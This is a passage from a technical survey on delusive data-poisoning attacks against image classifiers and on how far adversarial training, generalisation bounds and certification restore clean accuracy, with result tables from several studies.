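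Even if the Bayes error on D̂ were high, the error on D would not have to be. Zhang and colleagues argue that a high Bayes error limits the performance of any model, but that limit applies to perturbed inputs, and the victim's test inputs are clean. In the case with one point per class and a budget of 1, suppose the attacker moves 90% of each class to 0 and leaves the rest at −1 and +1. The Bayes error on D̂ is 45%, because no classifier can do better than chance on the examples at 0. A learner who fits the remaining 10% still classifies every clean example correctly. Conversely, the reversing attack raises the clean risk of standard training without raising the Bayes error.

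Adversarial training confirms that much of the information in the CIFAR-10 images survives the perturbations. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network adversarially on their perturbed images, its clean accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 28.12% under standard training. They stress that 74.5% is still far below the accuracy of a network trained in the standard way on clean images. That comparison overstates the attack's effect, because adversarial training can lower accuracy even on clean data, as it does in the Gaussian model. A comparison with adversarial training on the original images would have isolated the damage done by the perturbations.

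## How much accuracy does adversarial training recover?

Measuring the damage that survives adversarial training requires comparing a network trained adversarially on the perturbed images with one trained the same way on the originals. Tao and colleagues made this comparison in 2021 for the six attacks that had severely reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### The 2021 experiment

The attacker and the defender could each change every colour value by up to 8/255. For each training image, the defender searched for the worst-case change by starting at a random point within that limit and taking seven gradient steps, each a fifth of the limit long. Training lasted up to 150 passes through the data, with the stopping point chosen using 1,000 held-out images. Every figure comes from a single run.

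The table gives clean accuracy under five ways of training. "Random noise" means standard training on images with fresh random noise added, within the same budget. GAIRAT and FAT are variants of adversarial training that ranked highly at the time on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. GAIRAT gives more weight to images close to the boundary between classes, and FAT stops each search soon after finding a point that the network misclassifies.

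| Perturbation | Standard | Random noise | Adversarial | GAIRAT | FAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% | 81.90% | 87.43% |
| Autoencoder | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% | 79.96% | 85.51% |
| Adversarial | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% | 79.61% | 86.05% |
| Hypocritical | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% | 82.68% | 88.98% |
| Shared adversarial | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% | 82.05% | 84.39% |
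| Shared hypocritical | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% | 82.81% | 84.22% |
| Shared random | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% | 82.28% | 87.78% |

Ordinary adversarial training restores clean accuracy to between 82.84% and 86.74%. The average over the six attacks is 84.65%, half a point below the 85.18% that the same method reaches on untouched images. Almost all of the remaining gap to 94.62% therefore comes from the defence itself, which lowers accuracy even when nobody has tampered with the data.

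The differences between attacks are too small to rank them from a single run. With 10,000 test images, the random choice of images alone typically shifts an accuracy near 85% by about 0.4 points, and a second training run would shift it again. This variation is far too small to explain the recovery of at least 67 points on five of the six datasets.

FAT beats ordinary adversarial training on five of the six perturbed sets. Tao and colleagues suggest that this is because it aims for a tighter bound on the adversarial risk. But FAT is also 2.25 points more accurate on the original images, so it may simply reduce accuracy less in general. GAIRAT is less accurate than ordinary adversarial training on every dataset in the table, attacked or not, but it too recovers nearly all of the accuracy lost to the attacks.

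### Why random noise barely helps

Training with random noise also exposes the network to many inputs within the budget, but it recovers less than 3 percentage points of accuracy for five of the attacks. Even against shared random patterns, it reaches only 27.56% accuracy.

Such a pattern adds about 65,536 to the weighted sum that detects it. Fresh noise of the same size is as likely to raise the sum as to lower it. Its 3,072 products mostly cancel, so it typically shifts the sum by about 1,200, less than 2% of the pattern's contribution. The pattern stays as easy to detect as before, so the network goes on using it. An adversary with the same budget can subtract the pattern and remove all 65,536. It can even push the sum past zero, so that the image appears to lack the pattern.

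Random noise tests whether a network is stable in typical directions, but the attack uses a particular one. Adversarial training searches for that direction by following the gradient of the loss, which is steep there if the network relies on the attack's pattern.

### Other datasets and a task without labels

Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison in several other settings. When they tested transfer between networks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, adversarial training substantially improved clean accuracy in all cases. It also helped on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where they used the same budget and mixed in extra clean images. Both standard and adversarial training did better with more clean images.

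The experiment on larger images used a two-class subset of ImageNet, bulbuls (a kind of songbird) against jellyfish, at 224 by 224 pixels and with a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training again improved clean accuracy under every attack. However, the test set has only 100 images, so each image accounts for one percentage point. The results are good evidence that the defence works on photographs of this size, but they give only a rough estimate of how much accuracy it recovers.

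The most unusual test involved self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from pictures without human labels. Tao and colleagues rotated each CIFAR-10 image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a ResNet-18 to recognise the angle. A network that can do this has usually learned features that are useful for other tasks. The angle serves as a label, so an attacker can tie a perturbation to it. The attacks largely succeeded. The network learned poor features, which Tao and colleagues measured by training a simple classifier on them with clean, labelled images. Adversarial training significantly improved the features under every attack. They were slightly better than those from standard training on unperturbed images, which fits a hypothesis that robust networks transfer better to new tasks.

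### A loss and a gain in 2022

The following year, Tao and colleagues published a second set of measurements. They focused mainly on robust accuracy but also recorded clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained adversarially at the matched budget of 8/255. This time they included three attacks that other groups had developed since Feng and colleagues' autoencoder, and a new hypocritical perturbation of their own.

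| Perturbation of CIFAR-10 | Standard training | Adversarial training | Change from no attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.23% | 82.17% | – |
| Autoencoder | 17.22% | 81.25% | −0.92 |
| Error-minimising | 22.72% | 83.67% | +1.50 |
| Neural tangent | 11.15% | 82.99% | +0.82 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 8.60% | 77.35% | −4.82 |
| New hypocritical | 75.92% | 88.07% | +5.90 |

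The baseline is 3 points lower than in 2021, although the data, network and budget are the same. Details of the training recipe evidently affect accuracy, so accuracies from different papers cannot be compared directly. It is better to compare each result with the baseline in the same paper.

By that measure, three of the attacks have almost no effect on an adversarially trained network. Adversarial poisoning, the method of Fowl and colleagues, still lowers accuracy by nearly 5 points. The new hypocritical perturbation makes the network more accurate on clean images than training on unmodified data would. Tao and colleagues then computed both kinds of perturbation with a single crafting model and found similar results on other networks and datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200.

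| Dataset and network | No attack | Adversarial | Hypocritical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 93.95% | 87.50% | 96.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.15% | 52.14% | 62.22% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 49.34% | 49.52% | 55.92% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 77.15% | 73.24% | 87.20% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 83.03% | 79.34% | 87.61% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 80.08% | 78.17% | 88.04% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 80.83% | 74.61% | 87.04% |
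| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 85.81% | 82.43% | 89.14% |

Hypocritical perturbations raise clean accuracy in all eight rows, by between 2 and 10 points. Adversarial perturbations lower it in seven, by up to 6.45 points on SVHN. The exception is Tiny-ImageNet, where the change of 0.18 points is too small to be meaningful. The pattern is too consistent to come from random variation in single runs.

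### Why the two perturbations pull apart

The Gaussian model explains the gain. In this model, adversarial training on clean data discards weak but useful features because it subtracts the defender's budget from every mean. If the attacker has already increased every mean by the same amount, the subtraction only cancels that increase. Tao and colleagues prove that the defender then ends up with exactly the classifier that is best for clean data. Its robust accuracy is lower than that of a classifier adversarially trained on clean data, because it uses the weak features, which remain easy to reverse at test time.

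This loss of accuracy is harder to explain if features are only strong or weak. In that case, adversarial training on clean data already relies on the strong feature alone, and Tao and colleagues prove that it still does after the attacker lowers every feature's mean by the attack budget, so clean accuracy should not change. But real images probably have features of every strength in between, and an intermediate feature can remain useful when adversarial training weakens it, but not when the attacker has weakened it too.

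To illustrate this, we can extend the earlier example, which has one strong feature with mean 1 and 10,000 weak ones with mean 0.01, by adding 1,000 intermediate features with mean 0.03. Both budgets are 0.02, and all features have variance 1. The table gives the weights for one feature of each kind, from strong to weak.

| Training data | Clean accuracy, standard training | Weights after adversarial training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
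|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.6% | 0.98, 0.01, 0 | 89.3% |
| Every mean lowered by 0.02 | 57.7% | 0.96, 0, 0 | 84.1% |
| Every mean raised by 0.02 | 94.0% | 1, 0.03, 0.01 | 95.6% |

With clean data, adversarial training keeps a little of each intermediate feature (0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01). After the attacker lowers the means, only 0.01 is left, which is less than the 0.02 the defender subtracts, so she drops the intermediate features as well. Clean accuracy falls by about 5 points, whereas raising the means increases it by about 6. The results rank in the same order as those for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, although the numbers here were chosen for simplicity and nobody has measured how strong the features of real images are in this sense.

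The same reasoning may explain why the 2022 hypocritical perturbation raised clean accuracy by 5.90 points, while the 2021 version raised it by only 1.56. Tao and colleagues crafted the 2021 noise with a network trained in the standard way and the 2022 noise with one trained adversarially with a small budget of 2/255. An adversarially trained network doesn't use the most fragile features, so its noise would concentrate on those just strong enough to affect an adversarially trained victim.

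### What the perturbed images are worth

If a defender can tell which images are perturbed, whether she should discard them depends on how she trains the model. With standard training, perturbed images are almost useless. Liu and colleagues found that adding 45,000 images with their noise helped less than adding 5,000 clean ones.

The perturbed images are much more useful with adversarial training. Tao and colleagues kept part of CIFAR-10 clean and either discarded the rest or perturbed it, again with matched budgets of 8/255.

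| Share of images left clean | Clean part only | With adversarially perturbed rest | With hypocritically perturbed rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.90% | 77.71% | 87.49% |
| 20% | 70.99% | 76.94% | 88.30% |
| 40% | 77.11% | 78.54% | 86.46% |
| 60% | 80.33% | 82.46% | 85.29% |
| 80% | 81.60% | 82.03% | 82.72% |

A network trained on 5,000 clean images and 45,000 adversarially perturbed ones reaches about the same accuracy as a network trained on 20,000 clean images alone (77.71% against 77.11%). Adding the 45,000 perturbed images therefore helped roughly as much as adding 15,000 clean ones. The benefit shrinks as the clean share grows, but including the perturbed images never lowers clean accuracy in the table. This supports the original argument for the defence, that a defender can use suspicious data instead of filtering them out.

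### Replications and newer attacks

The figures from 2021 and 2022 predate most of the attacks now in use. Zhu and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026, adversarially training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 100 passes through the data. Their baseline of 85.10% is nearly the same as the 2021 baseline.

| Perturbation | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Change from no attack |
|---|---|---|
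| None | 85.10% | – |
| Random, per image | 85.07% | −0.03 |
| Robust | 85.99% | +0.89 |
| Stable | 85.99% | +0.89 |
| Error-minimising | 84.57% | −0.53 |
| Autoregressive | 84.54% | −0.56 |
| Game-theoretic | 84.37% | −0.73 |
| Neural tangent | 84.22% | −0.88 |
| Transferable | 84.10% | −1.00 |
| Adversarial | 82.70% | −2.40 |
| ENTF | 75.72% | −9.38 |
| Mutual-information | 70.56% | −14.54 |

The 2021 result holds up well for eight of the ten attacks. None of them lowers an adversarially trained network's accuracy by more than 2.4 points, though standard training on the same data leaves it below 25%. (Autoregressive noise usually has an ℓ2 budget, so it only approximately matches the defender's.) Adversarial noise again does the most damage of the eight, so the loss Tao and colleagues saw in 2022 was probably real, though perhaps smaller than their 4.82 points. The small gain from error-minimising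 noise did not recur.

The results for the robust and stable types are more surprising, since their designers built them to withstand adversarial training. They have no harmful effect when the defender's budget matches the attacker's, but they work when the defender's budget is smaller.

Wen and colleagues developed ENTF in 2023 specifically to poison adversarial training. It lowers the accuracy of an adversarially trained network by more than 9 points but barely affects standard training, which reaches 91.96% on the same images. A defender facing ENTF would therefore do better with standard training, but would have to know the attack in advance, because standard training does very badly against almost every other attack in the table.

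Zhu and colleagues' mutual-information noise does the most damage under both standard and adversarial training. Adversarial training raises clean accuracy from 9.95% to 70.56%, which is 14.54 points below adversarial training on clean data. The theorem still holds, since the noise stays within the budget. It implies that this network's adversarial risk on the perturbed distribution is at least about 29%. Either training failed to find a network with lower adversarial risk, or no network of this design can achieve it.

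The reason this noise succeeds where the others fail is less clear. Under adversarial training, it lowers the estimated mutual information between clean and perturbed features by 0.0915, compared with 0.0640 to 0.0731 for the eight older attacks. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' account of why unlearnable examples work. The result comes from the paper that introduces the attack, so a test by another group would be valuable.

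In another matched comparison, Liu and colleagues tested a new attack that uses linear-classifier noise. Adversarial training at 8/255 reached a clean accuracy of 79.25% on images with this noise, compared with 80.59% on clean images. They call it a practical victory that whoever scrapes the data must use such computationally demanding training and still does not fully recover accuracy. The training does demand a lot of computation, but at this budget their noise lowers accuracy by only 1.34 points.

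Other recent results are harder to use. Zhang and colleagues reached 74.5% accuracy by adversarial training on their Bayes-error perturbations, but this figure has no matching baseline. In other experiments, the baseline accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was between about 80% and 85%. If a similar baseline applies, their attack lowers accuracy by 6 to 11 points, which is close to the loss from ENTF. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) trained VGG-19 adversarially on eight perturbed datasets and also concluded that the defence defeats neural tangent noise, but their defender's budget was 4/255, half the attacker's usual budget.

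Adversarial training has been tested less than the attacks have on larger images and newer architectures. Zhu and colleagues tested their noise on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and on 100 classes of ImageNet. Under standard training, the noise lowered clean accuracy to 15.51% for the transformer on CIFAR-10 and to 1.03% for a ResNet-18 on the ImageNet classes. Their results for adversarial training at 8/255, like those of Liu and colleagues, are for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. For full-sized photographs, the evidence that adversarial training works still comes mostly from the 2021 results on images of bulbuls and jellyfish.

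## How strong is the guarantee for a real network?

The theorem guarantees a clean accuracy of at least 100% minus the adversarial risk on the perturbed distribution. Networks trained on images reach accuracy far above this minimum. Tao and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained networks from their 2022 CIFAR-10 experiments with AutoAttack, a combination of several strong test-time attacks, at the same budget of 8/255. The table gives averages over three training runs.

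| Perturbation of the training set | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Points below clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.99% | 35.18 |
| Autoencoder | 44.79% | 36.46 |
| Error-minimising | 47.25% | 36.42 |
| Neural tangent | 45.36% | 37.63 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 46.13% | 31.22 |
| New hypocritical | 35.44% | 52.63 |

With every perturbation except the hypocritical one, these networks classify 45 to 47% of test images correctly under attack and 77 to 84% without an attack. If their adversarial risk is similar on the perturbed distribution, the theorem guarantees only a little over half the accuracy they achieve.

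The theorem needs the adversarial risk on D̂, but the attacked images came from the clean test set. The two distributions are the same only in the first row, where nobody changed the training data and D̂ equals D. That row directly shows how loose the bound is, because the guarantee is at most 47% and the clean accuracy is 82%. A defender with untouched data cannot know that nobody changed it, so this is the best guarantee she can get from that network.

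In the other rows, robust accuracy on clean images is only a proxy. Measuring the right quantity would require perturbing the test images in the same way as the training images and then running AutoAttack on them. Tao and colleagues do not report such a test. Zhu and colleagues come closer by plotting training accuracy next to clean test accuracy during adversarial training, but the network has already fitted its training images, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones.

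The Gaussian model shows how misleading the proxy can be. After the inflating attack on 10,000 weak features, the adversarially trained classifier has an adversarial risk of 51.1% on clean data but only 8.1% on the perturbed data, where an adversary must undo the inflation before doing any harm. The guarantee for the hypocritical row may therefore be much better than 35%. After the reversing attack, both risks are 16.4%, because the classifier uses only the robust feature, which the attack did not change.

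### What the slack allows

The bound was almost exact for the standard classifier in the Gaussian model because the most harmful change an adversary could make was to undo the attack. Adversarial training removes this weakness, and the network's remaining adversarial examples lie in directions other than toward the clean image. They still count toward the bound, so it probably becomes looser as the defence succeeds.

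If the theorem guarantees 47% accuracy, an attacker could lower clean accuracy from 82% to 47% without contradicting it. Some attacks do exploit part of this gap at a matched budget. For example, mutual-information noise lowers an adversarially trained network's accuracy by 14.5 points. The theorem does rule out a fall to 10%, which would require an adversarial risk of at least 90% on the perturbed data.

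### From a sample to a distribution

Even the 47% figure is an estimate, and a defender who computes it from her training images will usually get a result that is too optimistic, because networks tend to resist perturbations of their training images much better than perturbations of new ones. This problem is known as robust overfitting.

*Does Order Matter* (2026) derives a condition under which this gap must appear. Suppose label noise keeps every model's average squared error on new data at or above σ², while a network has an average squared error of only s² on its training data. If moving an input by ρ changes the output by at most L·ρ, the root-mean-square error on worst-case training inputs is at most s + L·ρ. If that sum is below σ, the adversarial loss must be higher on new data than on the training data.

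*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes another way the same problem can arise. In its model, adversarial training generalises well if every training example contains a feature that the network can learn. If a few examples lack one, their loss stays high and the network memorises their noise to reduce it, which eventually ruins its robustness on new data. A delusive attack that hid the useful features of some images might have a similar effect.

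Khim and Loh put an upper limit on the gap. For two classes, a linear classifier with weights w, and a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the classifier's score, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

R_adv(f, D̂) ≤ average worst-case training loss + 2·M₂·B/√n + ε·M₁/√n + 3·√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here M₂ is the largest allowed length of w, M₁ is the largest allowed sum of the absolute values of its entries, and B is the length of the longest input. The term with B is the usual allowance for choosing among many classifiers, the term with ε is the extra allowance for an adversary, and the last term allows for an unlucky sample.

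For CIFAR-10 images on a scale from 0 to 1, B is at most √3,072, or about 55, and M₁ need not exceed 55 times M₂. With a budget of 8/255, the adversary's term is then at most 1.6% of the ordinary one. The last term is 0.018 for 50,000 examples and δ = 5%. The adversary can also weaken the guarantee through the training loss. It lowers each example's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so keeping the worst-case loss low may require larger weights, and hence a larger M₂.

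Khim and Loh's bound for neural networks is much weaker. Its penalty includes a product with one factor per layer, based on the size of that layer's weights. If ten layers each contribute a factor of 2, the product is 1,024. Dividing by √50,000, or about 224, still leaves more than 4, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound also overestimates the training loss, because it lets the adversary choose a different perturbation for every path through the network.

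Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, place no restriction on the classifier. They bound how far the adversarial risk of a classifier fitted to n examples can exceed the lowest possible adversarial risk. For inputs of d ≥ 3 numbers, the bound on the average excess shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). With 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, this factor is 0.996, compared with 1 for a single image. The bound is therefore useless unless the images vary in far fewer than 3,072 dimensions.

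Their result also requires a softer budget, in which the penalty for moving an input rises smoothly with distance. With a hard limit, a tiny error in the estimated distribution can greatly change the lowest possible adversarial risk. For example, suppose three equally common classes sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), distance is the sum of the absolute changes in both coordinates, and the budget is 1. An adversary can move all three to the origin, so the lowest possible risk is 2/3. If the class at (−1, 0) were slightly further left, the adversary could no longer move it to the same point as either of the others, and the lowest possible risk would drop to 1/3.

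Tao and colleagues left a bound on robust generalisation to future work, but their theorem already avoids part of the problem. Applied to the training set itself, it shows that the average clean loss on the original images is at most the worst-case loss on their perturbed copies, however badly the network has overfitted. The remaining gap, between loss on the original training images and loss on new clean images, is the ordinary generalisation gap, without an adversary.

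A defender can estimate that step by holding back some of her perturbed images. Suppose she holds back 10,000 and the network's worst-case error on them is 50%. Its error on their unseen originals is then at most 50%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, the clean risk is at most 51.2% with 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that the held-out images had no influence on training. An attacker who used the whole collection to compute the perturbations could violate that assumption, because information about the held-out images might reach the network through the training images.

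### The search for the worst point

The defender also needs the true worst case around each image, but a gradient search finds only the worst point it reaches. Tao and colleagues tested the same networks with searches of different strength, and their results show how much the estimate depends on the search. The table gives the estimated adversarial risk of networks trained adversarially on unperturbed data.

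| Search | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 43.37% | 28.17% |
| 20 steps | 49.37% | 42.85% |
| 100 steps | 49.65% | 43.98% |
| 100 steps with a different loss | 50.63% | 45.07% |
| AutoAttack | 53.01% | 49.50% |

The estimate of adversarial risk barely changes between 20 and 100 steps, but AutoAttack raises it by another 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on SVHN, so a stable estimate doesn't mean the search has converged. AutoAttack's figure is still a lower limit on the adversarial risk, since a better search might raise it further.

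An underestimate of this size is unlikely to break the guarantee. The search only needs to find a point where the loss is at least as high as on the clean image, even if other points are worse, and the slack in the bound is several times larger than the differences between the stronger searches. The guarantee could fail if the search missed the direction of the attack. A defender who searched with random noise, for example, would see hardly any errors while the network failed on clean images. A gradient search could also miss that direction if the network's loss were nearly flat around the perturbed images, because the gradient would then not show where the loss is higher.

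### Training on a smooth loss

Training cannot minimise the number of errors directly, because that number jumps as the parameters change and gives no gradient to follow. Training instead minimises a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, which is usually the cross-entropy. With logarithms to base 2, the cross-entropy is never lower than the error rate, so using it cannot push the computed figure below the clean risk; only overfitting and a weak search can.

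However, training on the surrogate can lead to a bad classifier. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) discusses a case in which both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. One classifier gives every point a tiny positive score, except the centre, which gets a tiny negative one. As the scores shrink towards zero, the adversarial surrogate risk approaches its minimum for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy. Yet the classifier's adversarial risk is 100%, because it mislabels nearly all negative examples where they are, and an adversary can move every positive example to the centre. Labelling every point "positive" would reduce the adversarial risk to 50%.

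Every convex loss fails this way on some distribution, but Frank calls such cases atypical. For data with a probability density, minimising a convex surrogate also minimises the adversarial risk exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. It is essentially unique if some optimal attack leaves no region where the two classes are equally likely.

Frank also proves how fast the adversarial risk improves with the surrogate. Suppose that, under an optimal attack, one class has a probability of at least 1/2 + α at every input. Then

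excess adversarial risk ≤ excess surrogate risk / ( φ(0) − C(1/2 − α) )

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value, φ(0) is the loss at a score of zero, and C(p) is the lowest average loss at an input where one class has probability p. For the cross-entropy to base 2, φ(0) is 1. If the more likely class always has a probability of at least 80%, reducing the excess surrogate risk by 0.01 lowers the limit on the excess adversarial risk by 0.036. At 60%, the corresponding figure is 0.34, so even a small excess in the surrogate permits a large excess in errors.

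If the attack cannot make the classes overlap, the denominator is 1. According to the matching results, this is the case for the cats and dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set at 8/255. For those images, the choice of loss is probably a minor problem compared with the difficulty of getting the worst-case loss close to zero.

### Replacing the search with a certificate

Tao and colleagues suggest that certified training could replace gradient search and give a better guarantee. A certificate gives an upper bound on the adversarial risk, which may be higher than the true risk. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, takes the range of possible values for each pixel and computes the resulting range for every quantity in the network, layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within the budget can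 change the answer.

The ranges from interval arithmetic are often too wide because it treats values as if they could vary independently, even when they depend on the same inputs. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 2. A small network computes a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), then outputs b − a. Since a ranges from 0 to 4 and b from 0 to 2, interval arithmetic puts the output between −4 and 2. But b can never exceed a, and the true range is −4 to 0.

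This error builds up with depth, and certified training compensates by keeping the network's ranges narrow. If such a network were certifiably correct on 40% of held-out perturbed images, its clean accuracy would be at least 40%, apart from sampling error, and a stronger search could not change that. Tao and colleagues proposed certified training as future work and used gradient search in their experiments, so their results do not show how much clean accuracy a certified network would keep.

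Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, avoids the search altogether by adding a penalty to the training loss. He assumes that a fraction β of the examples comes from an attacker's distribution Q and the rest from the original distribution P. The training sample then lies, with high probability, within a 1-Wasserstein distance ρ of P, where ρ is β times the distance between Q and P plus a term for sampling error. Since the average loss can rise by at most L per unit of that distance,

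loss on the original data ≤ average training loss + ρ·L

where L is the steepest rate at which the model's loss can change with its data. For linear and logistic regression, limits on L grow with the size of the weights, so minimising the right-hand side amounts to ordinary regularisation, the common practice of penalising large weights.

Farokhi's general theorem covers any model with a finite L, and he also works out logistic regression, although Tao and colleagues describe his method as limited to linear regression. His experiments include no neural networks. His three datasets contained 1,599 wines, 506 Boston neighbourhoods and 48,842 census records. The attacks replaced some records' inputs with random noise or changed their labels. Regularisation improved performance when the attacker had corrupted enough of the data, but reduced it when there was no attack. To set ρ from the theory,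 a defender would need to know how far the attacker's distribution is from the original one.

### Certifying a whole training run

Other methods test whether changing the training data could have changed a particular prediction. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes a region containing every set of parameters that training could produce under the allowed changes. The allowed changes may be small changes to the examples, as in a delusive attack, or adding or removing a limited number of examples. If every model in the region makes the same prediction for a test input, no allowed change could have altered that prediction.

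A defender can run this calculation on perturbed data because the original dataset is one of the allowed variations. The certificate then shows that the attack did not change a given prediction, but not that the prediction is correct. The theorem of Tao and colleagues does concern accuracy, but it allows the attack to change the model.

The method is sound, meaning it never certifies a prediction that could change, but it is incomplete, so it may fail to certify some predictions that are safe. Much of the difficulty comes from the repeated parameter updates, each of which subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the current parameters. If the parameters and this multiple are known only as intervals, interval arithmetic adds their widths, so the uncertainty grows with every step even when the real training run is converging.

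Lorenz and colleagues reduce this growth by treating each training step as an exact optimisation problem. They find the lowest and highest value each parameter could have after the step, given that the gradient depends on the old parameters. The table compares their certified accuracy with that of FullCert, an earlier interval-based method. Two-Moons is an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-circles, Iris contains flower measurements, and the third dataset concerns breast cancer diagnosis.

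| Dataset | Attacker's budget | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Two-Moons | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris, two classes | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| Iris, two classes | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Breast cancer | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

The exact steps help most at larger budgets, but they require solving 2m optimisation problems per training step for a model with m parameters. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so each step would involve about 22 million problems, each far larger than the ones Lorenz and colleagues solved.

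Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, encode the data changes, the entire training run and the final test in one optimisation problem. Its solution is the most damaging attack possible, so for the small models they studied, the method gives an exact answer to the bilevel problem that other researchers only approximate.

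Faster computers alone would not extend these certificates to the usual image experiments. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, known attacks leave a ResNet-18 trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10 no better than guessing. A sound certificate for that training procedure cannot guarantee higher accuracy than the network achieves under a real attack. A useful certificate at this budget would have to cover a more robust procedure, such as adversarial training, including its search for adversarial perturbations at every step.

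## What budget and what distance should the defender choose?

The theorem requires the defender's budget to be at least as large as the attacker's, which the defender doesn't know. If she guesses too low, the adversarial risk she measures no longer bounds the clean risk. If she guesses too high, the bound still holds but is looser, because her search includes images the attacker could not have started from.

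The Gaussian model shows both errors. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and the attacker has reversed them with a budget of 0.02. A defender who trains with a budget of 0.005 measures an adversarial risk of 13.3%, but her classifier gets 32.8% of clean examples wrong. With a budget of 0.5, she gets a good classifier that uses only the robust feature and has a clean risk of 15.9%, but she measures an adversarial risk of 30.9%, almost twice the clean risk.

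### Why a smaller budget can work better

In 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 victim, Tao and colleagues varied the defender's budget against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Clean accuracy was highest at a defender's budget of about 0.4 against the adversarial and hypocritical patterns shared across a class, and at about 0.25 against perturbations computed separately for each image. Random patterns were the easiest to defend against, since a budget of about 0.1 reduced their effect significantly. Too large a budget slightly lowered accuracy, while too small a budget left much of the damage.

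These results are consistent with the theorem. A matched budget is enough to guarantee the bound, but a smaller one may be enough against a particular attack. One reason appears in the Gaussian model. The table shows clean accuracy after adversarial training, again with 10,000 weak features and an attacker's budget of 0.02.

| Defender's budget | No attack | Reversed features | Inflated features |
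|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 89.7% |
| 0.005 | 91.0% | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| 0.01 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 91.0% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.03 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The reversing attack uses its whole budget of 0.02 to move each weak feature's mean from 0.01 to −0.01. Because the new mean is only 0.01 from zero, a defender needs only half the attack's budget to discard the feature. Against the inflating attack, the best defense budget is almost exactly equal to the attack's.

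A similar calculation applies to the random class patterns with values between −8 and 8. A pattern adds about 65,536 to the weighted sum that detects it. The pattern's values have an average size of 4, so an adversary who may change each of the 3,072 colour values by one step can lower that sum by about 12,288. Changing each value by about 5.3 steps is therefore enough to cancel the pattern, although the attacker used up to 8 steps per value.

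The ℓ2 distance allows no such reduction, because cancelling a pattern of length 0.5 takes a change of length 0.5. Yet a budget of 0.1 considerably weakened the effect of the random patterns. Perhaps a network stops relying on a pattern once the picture itself predicts the label more reliably, well before an adversary can erase the pattern.

Adversarial training itself also lowers accuracy, and larger budgets lower it more. In practice, the best budget balances the damage that remains against the accuracy lost to the defence.

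### Ten attacks at four budgets

Zhu and colleagues measured this compromise for ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacker's budget was 8/255, though autoregressive noise usually has an ℓ2 budget instead. The table shows the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 at four defender budgets.

| Perturbation | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Autoregressive | 92.45% | 89.81% | 87.09% | 84.54% |
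| Transferable | 91.70% | 89.29% | 86.07% | 84.10% |
| Neural tangent | 87.87% | 88.36% | 86.27% | 84.22% |
| Adversarial | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
| Error-minimising | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| Game-theoretic | 17.66% | 71.21% | 86.54% | 84.37% |
| Stable | 19.41% | 29.77% | 86.82% | 85.99% |
| Robust | 30.64% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
| ENTF | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
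| Mutual-information | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

For eight of the ten attacks, the best of these budgets is below 8/255. A defender who knew which attack she faced could gain between 0.8 and 7.9 percentage points of accuracy by choosing the best budget. But a budget that is slightly too small can sharply reduce accuracy. Going from 6/255 to 4/255 lowers it by 57 points against stable noise, and going from 4/255 to 2/255 lowers it by 66 points against adversarial noise.

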